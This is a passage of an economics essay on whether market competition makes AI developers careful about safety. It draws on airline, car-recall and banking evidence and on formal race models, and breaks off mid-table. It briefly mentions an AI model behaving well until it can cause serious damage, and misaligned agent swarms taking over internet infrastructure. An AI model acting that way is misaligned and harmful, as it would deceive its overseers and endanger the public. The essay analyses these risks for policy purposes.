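Commercial aviation is a fairly good place to test whether customers discipline careless companies, because passengers care about crashes and crashes make the news. Airlines carry insurance against most of the direct costs of an accident, but they can't insure against passengers who stop booking.

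*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared each airline's demand after a crash with an estimate of what it would have been without one. It found little or no effect for accidents before the United States deregulated its airlines, and only weak signs that passengers stayed away after more recent crashes. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage) describes the loss of demand as temporary and puts it at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline.

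Airlines don't seem to compete openly on safety either. Ian Savage calls safety arguably an airline's most important quality, but writes that it "rarely figures into overt inter-firm rivalry". Airlines advertise fares and legroom instead. If Zuckerberg is right that alignment will decide which AI company wins, AI will work differently from the airline industry, where a failure can kill customers.

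One possible explanation for these results is that passengers keep booking because they trust federal inspectors to ground a dangerous airline. Deregulation in 1978 freed fares and routes but left the federal safety rules in place, so none of this evidence comes from an unregulated market. Passengers might watch safety much more closely in an unregulated market. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also points out that air travel in 1988 was 41% above its pre-deregulation trend and that safety had improved despite the extra traffic. Fiercer competition evidently did not make flying more dangerous, but airlines had a federal safety regulator, which frontier developers lacked.

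The evidence from car recalls is more mixed. Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild studied recalls in the American car industry from 1975 to 1999 and found that makers with a better reputation for quality lost more market share after a recall. Askell and colleagues cite this work as a sign that safety failures and reputation have no simple relationship. The finding supports the argument that a good reputation can be worth protecting, but it also means that companies with a poor reputation, which the public would most like to be careful, have less to lose.

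Switching to another developer can also be expensive. Askell and colleagues count switching costs among the advantages of being first in a market, because customers who have built their work around one system stay with it. CrowdStrike kept the great majority of its customers after its 2024 outage, probably in part because replacing security software across a large company is slow and risky. A business that has connected a model to its records and trained its staff to use it may face a similar problem. Switching should be easier for a business that already uses several models, and developers are trying to win each other's customers.

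Meta's own history complicates Zuckerberg's argument. Thomas reports that, weeks before Zuckerberg's post, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits by American states alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. If the states were right, many users kept using a product that harmed them, and the pressure to change came from state governments. A defender could fairly reply that the settlement shows existing law at work, and that Zuckerberg and Huang rely partly on existing law.

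### How much of the harm comes back

The premise that "enough" of the harm returns to the developer is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* and lowers the chance of a disaster by *p*. The disaster would do harm *H*, and the developer would bear a share *s* of it. A developer that cares only about profit will pay for the safeguard if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *c*.

A safeguard that lowers the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one percentage point is worth $200 million to society. If the safeguard costs $50 million, a developer will buy it only if the developer would bear more than a quarter of the harm. If it costs $5 million, a share above 2.5% is enough. The market argument therefore works well for cheap precautions, even when developers would bear only a small share of the harm, but badly for expensive ones.

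Share prices offer a way to estimate *s*, since investors have money at stake in guessing what an accident will cost a company. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that airlines' shares fell after crashes by more than chance would explain, but that the loss was small compared with the total cost to society. Moses and Savage put shareholders' average loss at $4.5 million. If a crash kills 100 people and each death is counted as a loss of $2 million, that is a little over 2% of the harm. The true share is probably higher, because insurers cover much of the rest and can charge a careless airline more later. How much higher depends on how well insurers can tell careless airlines from careful ones.

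Aircraft makers lose more. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, used stock market data to study fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and found that the manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million. After trying to separate out the effects of regulation and lawsuits, Chalk concluded that they could not explain all of the loss. This is probably the most encouraging result for Zuckerberg. A manufacturer's customers are airlines, which know a lot about aircraft, and many of a frontier developer's customers are also businesses. But people already suspected the aircraft's structure in these crashes, and an AI developer might escape a similar penalty if nobody could tell whether the fault lay in its model or in the software around it.

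A fall in its share price may not change how a company behaves. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein also found large movements in airline share prices after accidents, but attributed them to investors using the shares for short-term trading. They concluded that the losses gave airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

Economists have disagreed about recalls in much the same way. In 1985 Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders of American drug and car makers lost far more from a recall than its direct costs. Three years later George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of such a loss.

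Jarrell and Peltzman also found that shareholders of competing companies lost money, whereas Zuckerberg's argument depends on rivals gaining from a failure. If customers react to one bad accident by distrusting the whole industry, a careful company suffers too and gets a smaller reward for its care. Amodei seemed to have a similar idea in mind at Dreamforce. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he used the example of a carmaker whose competitor has a safety incident, and said the responsible response was to "look at our own record" instead of attacking the competitor. A shared loss gives companies a reason to want their rivals to be careful, but it doesn't give them a way to make their rivals careful.

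### When the first failure may be the last

Reputation works through repeated experience. A customer has a bad experience and tells others, and the company changes its ways or shrinks. Engineers and customers could learn from many airline and car accidents, and even the worst accidents left both industries standing and nearly all their customers unharmed.

An extreme AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from the failure and do better next time. Grey and Segerie define an existential risk as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Askell and colleagues write that in less extreme cases, customers could wait and see which systems fail, but this leaves everyone exposed in the meantime, and the exposure grows as people use AI for more critical work. They add that if one developer made a sudden leap in capability, its advantage might be so large that customers' opinions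 would hardly matter to it. They treat such a leap as a hypothesis, and note that courts and markets could also fall behind if progress were merely fast.

Defenders have a good answer to part of this objection. Smaller incidents often precede large disasters, and a market can react to them, as the alarm over the Hugging Face incident suggests. Executives also have their own lives and fortunes to protect, so they have reason to avoid a catastrophe even without pressure from customers.

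But small failures help developers prevent a large one only if they resemble it. Minor data leaks would push developers to prevent leaks, but might do nothing to protect against a model that behaves well until it can cause serious damage. An executive's fear of catastrophe also reflects only a small part of what the public could lose. Accepting a tiny risk of death in return for a large fortune may be reasonable for the executive, but it is a terrible bet for the eight billion people who share the risk without getting the fortune.

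### Why neglect can lose and care can lose too

Zuckerberg's prediction that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" could be true without making developers careful enough. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on alignment and its agent stops deleting customers' files. The work pays for itself many times over. Another $20 million would pay for tests of a rare danger to outsiders. Customers would never notice those tests, while spending the same money on an earlier release would win new contracts. The developer would fall behind if it skipped the first investment, but it might also fall behind if it made the second.

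Askell and colleagues argue that a company invests in safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere, and that rivalry brings that point sooner by making speed more valuable. They assume only that safety work adds less speed than other things the company could buy. Huang called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice", and for some work he is right. For example, alignment research contributed to a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. That method helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

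That history also supports the claim that competition can make safety cheaper. Developers have good reason to look for cheaper ways to meet a demand their customers already have, but much less reason to look for cheaper protection against harms that customers don't notice. A developer that finds a better safety method may also keep it secret as an advantage over rivals, in which case the cost falls only for that company.

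The market argument is stronger if a developer gains little by being first, because it would then lose little by testing for a few more months. Askell and colleagues admit that the gain may be small, since later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that later companies often do better. They also note that drug companies gain a great deal from being early but don't race each other to sell untested medicines. They attribute this to regulation, industry standards, liability and market forces, which together keep safety from falling below a level that regulators and consumers accept.

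## The argument that competition leads to a small chance of catastrophe

Critics of the market can accept that customers punish a developer whose agents delete files or leak data. They argue that competition makes developers steadily better at whatever customers notice, but leaves in place a small chance of a catastrophe that customers do not foresee. This can happen without anyone being greedy or foolish, because each company can make sensible decisions about its own business and still add to a danger that almost everyone, including the companies, would pay to remove.

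### Cutting a week of tests

Suppose a developer plans several weeks of final tests on a new model for rare dangers to outsiders. If it cuts one week, it reaches customers sooner and gains $200 million in sales. Cutting a second week adds $150 million, a third $100 million and a fourth $40 million. Each week it cuts also adds 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000) to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. The developer would bear only $500 billion of that, because it can't lose more than the company is worth.

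Each week cut therefore costs the developer an expected $50 million (1/10,000 of $500 billion). Cutting each of the first three weeks brings in more than that and cutting the fourth brings in less, so the developer cuts three. Each week cut costs society an expected $1 billion (1/10,000 of $10 trillion), which is five times what cutting the most profitable week brings in.

Rivals can make the same calculation. If five developers all cut three weeks of testing, none of them reaches customers ahead of the others, so none gains extra sales, but the added risk remains. The cut makes each release 0.03 percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe. With ten such releases a year, the added risk is about 0.3% a year. At that rate, a disaster that showed the tests were worth running would take about 300 years on average to occur, and there is a 74% chance that a whole century would pass without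 one.

The five developers are stuck at a local optimum, meaning that no single company can raise its expected profit by a small change, although a larger change, or one that several companies make together, would leave everyone better off. Restoring the third week of tests would lose a developer $100 million in sales and avoid $50 million in expected losses, while cutting a fourth week would gain it $40 million in sales and add $50 million in expected losses. But if all five restored all their tests, each would keep its usual sales and save $150 million in expected losses on every release. Customers would wait three weeks longer, which matters if the true risk is much smaller than in the example. A single developer might also escape by automating the tests so that three weeks' work took a day, but it would have to spend heavily for a long time before it saved anything.

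### Outsiders, rivals and missing feedback

People who make this argument often run together three mechanisms that can each produce such a result without the others.

The externality is the simplest. When the world loses $1 billion, the developer counts only $50 million of it, and would do so even if it had no rivals. The legal scholar Noam Kolt gives an everyday case in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. AI tools that write code sometimes introduce security holes. The programmers who use the tools suffer a little, but most of the harm falls on people who use the finished software and have never dealt with the tool's developer. These people would struggle to sue, because the programmer should perhaps have checked the code and because each person's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. Their combined losses could still exceed what any company or insurer could pay. Bengio and colleagues argue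 more generally that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Competition can push developers into risks that leave them all worse off, even when no outsider would be harmed. Suppose the catastrophe would cost each of the five developers $500 billion, whoever caused it, and would hurt nobody else. When one developer cuts a week, the five together take on $250 million in expected losses, and the sales it wins come from the other four. The cut is still profitable for that developer, because it gets all the sales and bears only $50 million of the expected loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly distinguishes a conventional externality, whose cost falls entirely on a third party, from a race whose danger falls on every player alike.

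An opinion piece in the Financial Express illustrates the trap with OpenAI, which could lose its technological lead if it spent another six months testing its next model while Anthropic and Google carried on. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that speeding up is a developer's best reply whatever its rivals do, since it wins a lead if they hold back and avoids obsolescence if they don't. That is probably too strong, because it treats the choice as all or nothing, and a developer whose rivals have slowed down may lose little by slowing down as well. The size of the effect depends on the details of the race, which economists have begun to model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), for example, separates the contest from the externality and finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

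Missing feedback can cause harm even when no outsiders or rivals are involved. The developer in the example knows the risk exactly, but a real one has to learn from experience. A manager with a deadline cuts a week of tests, sales rise, nothing goes wrong, and the shorter schedule becomes normal. The next manager tries cutting another week. A company that adjusts this way would cut the fourth week too, because the extra $40 million appears in its accounts and the $50 million expected loss doesn't.

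An industry may come to take more risks even if no manager ever reasons like this. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that in highly competitive markets with large rewards for being first, firms that take risks tend to do better, and risk-taking may become common among the firms that survive. The claim is based on economic theory and studies of other fields. Direct studies of how AI companies invest in safety were lacking at the time.

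A remedy for one mechanism may do nothing for another. A developer that had to pay the full $10 trillion would keep all its tests even if its rivals cut theirs. An agreement among the five developers could free them from the trap but might still be too lax for everyone else. If a week of extra tests cost the industry $300 million in delayed sales, the five would agree to skip it, because they would bear only $250 million of the $1 billion in expected losses. Neither liability nor an agreement helps much if nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is.

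### Hidden risk in banking before 2008

Banking is a real case of competition in hidden risk. Rajan (2005) described the problem before the 2008 crash in *The Greenspan Era*, a speech he gave as head of research at the International Monetary Fund. He recalled that bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s earned mostly fixed salaries, faced little competition and feared a run by depositors. They were extremely cautious, and their customers got poor service. Deregulation brought in managers whose pay depended on doing better than their competitors.

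Managers could most easily look better by taking a tail risk that investors couldn't see. A manager who guarantees other people's debts collects fees year after year and appears to beat the competition at no extra risk, until a borrower defaults. Other managers have reason to copy the strategy, because a manager who fails along with everyone else can blame the market and find another job. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, the paper that accompanied the speech, adds that the managers' collective behaviour made these rare losses more likely. Rajan also warned that years of calm were no evidence of safety.

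*Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009), written from the Bank of England, covers the same period. Between October 1998 and June 2007, banks' balance sheets more than tripled while their models relied on data from unusually quiet years. British regulators required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years shock. The economy's worst fall in the 25 years before 2007 was 1.4%, but the typical once-in-25-years fall over a much longer record was 3.8%. Haldane estimates that anyone who used data from the quiet decade to price insurance against a halving of British share prices would have charged almost 90% too little.

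Competition made this worse. Haldane describes risk managers losing arguments to the people who brought in the profits, as each bank tried to keep up with the others' returns. When officials asked a group of banks why their stress tests were so mild, one banker said that nobody had an incentive to run severe ones, because in a shock that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs anyway, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank.

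Frontier developers can't count on a rescue as the bankers could, because a government can lend to a failing bank but may have no way to reverse an AI catastrophe. This gives developers one more reason to be careful. But they may also be more likely than banks to underestimate the risk. By Haldane's count, financial crises had come about once a decade, in 1987, 1998 and 2007, and banks still underestimated them, whereas the wait in the example would be 300 years.

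Banks also had public supervisors throughout. Haldane admits that the good years misled officials as much as bankers, and that the tests officials required reflected this. The crash is therefore good evidence that competition can reward hidden risk, but it doesn't show that a regulator would find the risk in time. Economists also disagree about how much of the crisis came from bankers' incentives rather than from other causes, such as large inflows of cheap money from abroad. Rajan himself thought private incentives often worked.

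### What has to be true of frontier AI

For the argument to apply to frontier AI, some precautions must lower the chance of catastrophe without making the model much better for its buyers, and skipping them must increase sales. The developer must bear a small enough share of the harm, and rivals must be ready to take any customers it gives up. The catastrophe must also be rare enough, and different enough from everyday faults, that people don't learn its probability in time.

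The argument holds even if the catastrophe is a $10 trillion disaster rather than human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that it is much easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than that it could end the species. A $10 trillion disaster would count only as severe disruption by that standard.

The premise about sales is fairly easy to accept. Bengio and colleagues point out that countries may also have to choose between speed and safety when they see AI as a strategic contest. There is less direct evidence that developers neglect rare dangers more than common ones. Kolt reports that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety, but that figure dates from around the time ChatGPT appeared and doesn't cover companies' internal work.

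*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. When the question gave biased AI as one example of such research, 70% still wanted more, but fewer wanted "much more". The paper takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. That may be true, but less emphatic answers to a reworded question are weak evidence for it.

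### Safety that also sells

The best part of Zuckerberg's case is that much safety work improves the product. Suppose, in the example, that each week of tests also finds bugs, and that fixing them adds $60 million in sales. The developer then gains $140 million from cutting the first week, $90 million from the second and $40 million from the third, so it cuts two weeks instead of three. The expected cost to society falls from $3 billion to $2 billion per release. Demand for a better product makes the public safer here, but the developer still profits from cutting two weeks of tests.

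A company's place in the supply chain may also matter. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build services on it. Competition generally leads the service firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model provider may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work to the other firms. If this is right, Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for the service firms than for frontier developers, the companies the dispute is about.

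### Whether small failures give enough warning

The wait is 300 years only if people learn nothing until the catastrophe happens. If the same flaw also caused 1,000 minor incidents for every catastrophe, an added catastrophe risk of 0.3% a year would mean about three minor incidents a year, and the first warning would arrive in months. This objection would defeat the argument about missing feedback if people could recognise the minor incidents as warnings.

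*AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites a Stanford count of documented AI incidents that rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The count mixes many kinds of failure, and it can rise simply because more people use AI. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe requires knowing which incidents have the same cause as a catastrophe would, and how many of them to expect for each large disaster.

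Experts disagree about this even when they look at the same event. Narayanan and Kapoor found the attack on Hugging Face partly reassuring. Amodei thinks that agents just as misaligned but more capable could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A similar disagreement arose in banking. The financial system survived the crashes of 1987, 1998 and 2000, and many people took this as proof of its strength. Rajan asked whether those shocks had been large enough, and in the right places, to test it.

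Even a perfect warning would only cure ignorance. The developer in the example knew the odds exactly and still cut three weeks.

### Developers who would suffer too

Another objection is that nobody wants to cause a disaster that would ruin them too. The example already includes a $500 billion loss to the developer, which is 5% of the harm. A developer that would bear more than 10% would keep the third week of tests, and one that would bear more than 20% would cut no tests. Self-interest can therefore be enough to prevent cuts even if the developer would bear only part of the loss, and people who run these companies may also consider their own lives and families. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies a related case, examining when two competing firms would slow down without government help if a disaster would permanently end their profits.

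An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, argues that a developer stands to make trillions of dollars if it automates the economy, while a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to hold it liable. By comparison, Richard Fuld, the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, held shares in the bank that were once worth hundreds of millions of dollars and became almost worthless when it failed. He had strong reason to prevent the failure, although he had also taken out hundreds of millions over the years before.

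Fear of dying has not stopped frontier developers either. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for making Anthropic's systems safe, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than one in ten. He may well believe that his work lowers that chance, and that if he left, less careful people would take over. People inside a company caught in the trap would reason this way. David Sacks replies that labs that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval. A single lab can, but in the example, a developer that alone restored all its tests would lose $450 million in sales on each release and reduce the added risk only from 0.30% to 0.24% a year.

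### When nobody knows the probability

The 0.01 percentage points in the example is a guess, because catastrophes are too rare to measure the real figure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes an alternative in which a company compares its model's risk with that of a competitor's model. This is easier, but it could hide a decline in safety across all the developers. If each developer accepts whatever risk its rivals already run, all five can drop three weeks of tests without any looking worse than the others.

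The argument holds only for a range of probabilities. Cutting the first week of tests, for example, would bring the developer $200 million in sales. If cutting it adds more than 0.04 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the developer's own expected loss is above $200 million, and it keeps the week without any outside pressure. If cutting it adds less than 0.002 percentage points, society's expected loss is below $200 million, and an earlier release may be better for everyone. Between those two figures, the market leads the developer to cut the week even though society's expected loss is above $200 million. The upper figure is 20 times the lower one because the developer bears a twentieth of the harm.

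The lower limit falls towards zero if the extra sales come only from rivals, because society then gains little from haste. But customers do gain something from having a better model sooner. Anthropic took in roughly $1.3 billion a week from all its models in the third quarter of 2026, so early access to one improved model could plausibly be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a week. The upper limit holds only if the developer knows the risk, and after a long run of successful releases it will probably underestimate it.

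Kolt wants regulators to give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. This makes sense when a mistake in one direction loses a few weeks and a mistake in the other costs $10 trillion. But Kolt's principle doesn't specify how much extra weight to give, and a regulator who gave enough could justify stopping almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also decline to put numbers on their predictions. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, and they fear that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters worse.

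Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating the risk of catastrophe as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how developers train, test and hold back their models. A developer can therefore lower the risk without knowing exactly how large it is, but it needs a rough estimate to decide how many weeks of delay are worthwhile. Testing is one of the few ways to get that estimate, so a developer that cuts three weeks of testing also learns less about the risk it is adding.

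## What economic models say about competition and safety

In the last example, the developer's decision to cut three weeks of tests depended on the figures chosen. Economists have built formal models of the same problem, and competition makes companies less safe in some of them and safer in others.

Nearly all the models assume that competition makes companies do more of whatever takes business from a rival, but they differ on what that is. Race models assume a large prize for arriving first and a disaster that would hurt every competitor, so companies compete on speed, and safety work slows them down. Product-market models assume that accidents cost a company money, so a safer company has lower costs and can take sales from the others. The choice between these assumptions largely determines whether competition reduces or improves safety in a model.

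### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned an ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the teams' enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

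Now let one team, not knowing how able anyone is, lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e* / µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*e* × *n*), or zero if µ is at least *e* × *n*. With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams face a 50% risk of disaster and five teams face an 80% risk. Halving the enmity cuts these figures to zero and 60%. A larger µ also lowers the risk, because a team gains less from skimping on safety when ability counts for more.

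A company could have maximum enmity without feeling any hostility toward its rivals. If it counted only its own profits and would go bankrupt if a rival won, it would earn nothing whether a rival won or an AI disaster occurred. Its enmity would be lower if its executives also valued their own lives.

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous when each team learns its own ability. With two teams, and µ and *e* still at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. A weak team has little to lose by skimping on safety, since it probably would not have won anyway. Its skimping puts pressure on stronger teams to skimp too.

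### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical value. With more firms than that, each one still races, although it expects a loss even if it gets there first.

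It can be rational for a company to build a technology that it would prefer nobody built. In a hypothetical example, success is worth $100 billion to the winner, a disaster would cost each company $500 billion, and the chance of disaster is 20%. The winner's expected result is 80% of $100 billion minus 20% of $500 billion, a loss of $20 billion, so each company would prefer that nobody build the technology. But if a rival is going to build it, a company that stays out expects to lose $100 billion, while one that joins with an even chance of winning expects to lose $60 billion. Even if its entry raised the chance of disaster to 25%, it would expect to lose $87.5 billion, which is still less than it would expect to lose by staying out.

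Dziuda puts it as "because other firms are racing" in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result with a different method and calls the range in which companies deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

The model also offers another way to read Amodei's call for a slowdown, which David Sacks treated with suspicion. A company in such a race would want rules that bound everyone, for its own sake, and would have no reason to stop racing until it got them. This would explain its behaviour without assuming public spirit or a wish to hold back competitors, though the model is compatible with either motive.

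In the model, more money or computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. It can also make a catastrophic outcome less likely if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it makes catastrophe more likely. When there are few competitors, a limit on computing power could therefore slow safety work as well as progress toward AGI. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The three economists also see merit in a cautious public AI project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

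### Whether more rivals make it worse

A year earlier, one of the three had reached a different conclusion about numbers in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In the paper's model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and so more likely to win the contest. But if the loosest player crosses an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

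In this model, a single developer would be safer than two, but two can be the most dangerous number. The gain from loosening restrictions a little is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. This is 1/4 for two developers and 4/25 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors. If developers fear the catastrophe much more than they value the prize, each additional rival beyond the second makes them less reckless.

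The two results can both be right because the models treat a new entrant differently. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms share a fixed budget, which leaves less for safety. In Polborn's model, players can add restrictions without paying for them, and only the least restrictive player's choice creates danger, so an extra player adds no separate hazard. Frontier developers pay for safety work and can each cause an accident, so the first model seems closer to their situation. I would not use either model to justify breaking up or merging companies.

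In Polborn's other result, which holds for any number of players, everyone ends up with the same restrictions, and the player who most values winning determines how strict those can be. If four companies were cautious and one was eager to win, all five would behave like the eager one, because a company stricter than the loosest would lose ground without making anyone safer.

### When two firms can hold back

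*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and respond, rather than deciding only once. Each advances its technology at a fixed speed until it chooses to stop, after which it can't restart. Advancing raises a firm's profits but also the chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stopped advancing. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

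That limit can disappear if firms are slow to notice when a rival stops. The firm that stops first may lose ground for a long time, and if the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster. The outcome also depends on trust, since each firm may suspect that the other would never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. At middling levels they may either stop at once or race to the end, and at high levels two sensible firms will very probably stop. Not every increase in detection speed helps, because faster detection also reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

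*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. A safety threshold, which represents factors such as alignment research and public preparedness, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm moving at full speed. There is danger only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

In an example with two firms, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% a year if both pace themselves, moving only as fast as safety allows. Pacing is better for the two firms together if racing carries a danger equivalent to more than a 5% chance of disaster a year. If the danger is lower than that, the firms race. If it is somewhat higher, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is much higher, only pacing is stable, because a firm that found itself ahead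 would rather stop than add to the danger, even if its rival kept going.

This is the most hopeful of the race models, since profit-seeking firms can slow down without government intervention. But both firms in it agree on how dangerous racing is, whereas Amodei and Zuckerberg do not. Each firm can also see how advanced the other is. In a version where firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, the slowdown is harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

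That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made matters worse, but the teams in their model choose only once, so learning about a rival's ability can only change how much risk they take. Firms that interact repeatedly can use information to reward restraint and respond to a breach. Even so, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes it unstable near the end, when a company might break away and win.

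### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan tries to quantify the race with a model in which three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. A lab that gets there earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the stakes of all three.

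In the model, the racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. The rule would have to be very strict, because computing power doubles every six months and halving the share that goes to capability research delays the end of the period by only about four months. By Gan's formula, reaching 69 months would mean cutting that share from 50% in the race to roughly 0.06%.

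The chance of catastrophe is higher in the race than under the common rule because labs compete for the prize and because each lab ignores danger it creates for the others. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap. Removing it after labs already account for the danger to others closes much less, because a lab that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to every other reason to hurry. Averaged over the two orders, competition explains 65% of the gap. This average assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and it falls to 44% if that chance is 25%.

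These percentages depend on several assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats them as illustrations. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to whatever makes them choose that share. At that pace, another month of delay would reduce the accumulated danger by about 11 times the reduction that a lab would forgo because of impatience and the neglected danger alone, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest. A real lab might instead hurry because it thinks the danger is small. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed pace.

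Some of the conclusions depend less on the exact figures. One lab's restraint achieves less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only part of the way. In the model, audits that don't limit the pace of development, like those in the White House Accord of September 2026, do not slow the race. Complete openness would slow all labs to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead if every lab published its findings immediately. Gan notes that real open releases come late and leave much out, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

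### Markets in which accidents cost money

Tsoy considers a more ordinary case, such as several travel agencies whose chatbots use the same company's language model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, that agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can pay for extra safety training, as can the model's provider. Nobody is racing to finish first, and safety training does not make the model less useful.

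An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take sales from the others. Because its gains are their losses, competition leads agencies to spend more on safety than is best for the industry's total profit. Suppose five agencies offer moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and each doubling of safety training halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the agencies aim for about 1.5 times as much safety training as would be best for industry profit, but still about 3% less than would be best for the agencies and their customers together.

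Even here, more competition does not always increase safety. Additional rivals reduce each agency's profits and therefore its incentive to invest, so total investment can fall.

The provider may underinvest in safety because it bargains over fees with each agency separately. The agencies might all be willing to pay for more safety work, but no single negotiation secures it. A subsidy could help. In this model, a minimum standard for either the provider or the agencies never lowers total safety, although a very strict one might drive companies out of the market.

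Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The model's measure of welfare also doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to customers.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Minimum standards work less well in the economic model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). One developer first builds a general AI model, and one deployer then adapts it for a particular use. Both can improve the product's performance and safety, and they share the revenue.

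In their simplest case, with dollars added for illustration, every point of performance or safety in the finished product brings in $1 million, which the two companies split evenly. Adding *x* points of either costs a company *x*²/100 million dollars, so each point costs more than the last. With no rules, each company adds 25 points of safety and 25 of performance, because another point of either would cost it more than the $500,000 it would get back. The product has 50 points of safety, and each company makes a profit of $37.5 million.

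Now a regulator requires the deployer's product, which already has 50 points of safety, to have at least 40. The developer can stop working on safety because it knows the deployer must supply all 40 points to sell anything. The product's safety falls to 40 points, the developer's profit rises to $38.75 million, and the deployer's profit falls to $22.75 million.

| Rule | Developer's safety work | Deployer's safety work | Total safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
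|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $37.5m | $37.5m |
| Deployer must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $38.75m | $22.75m |
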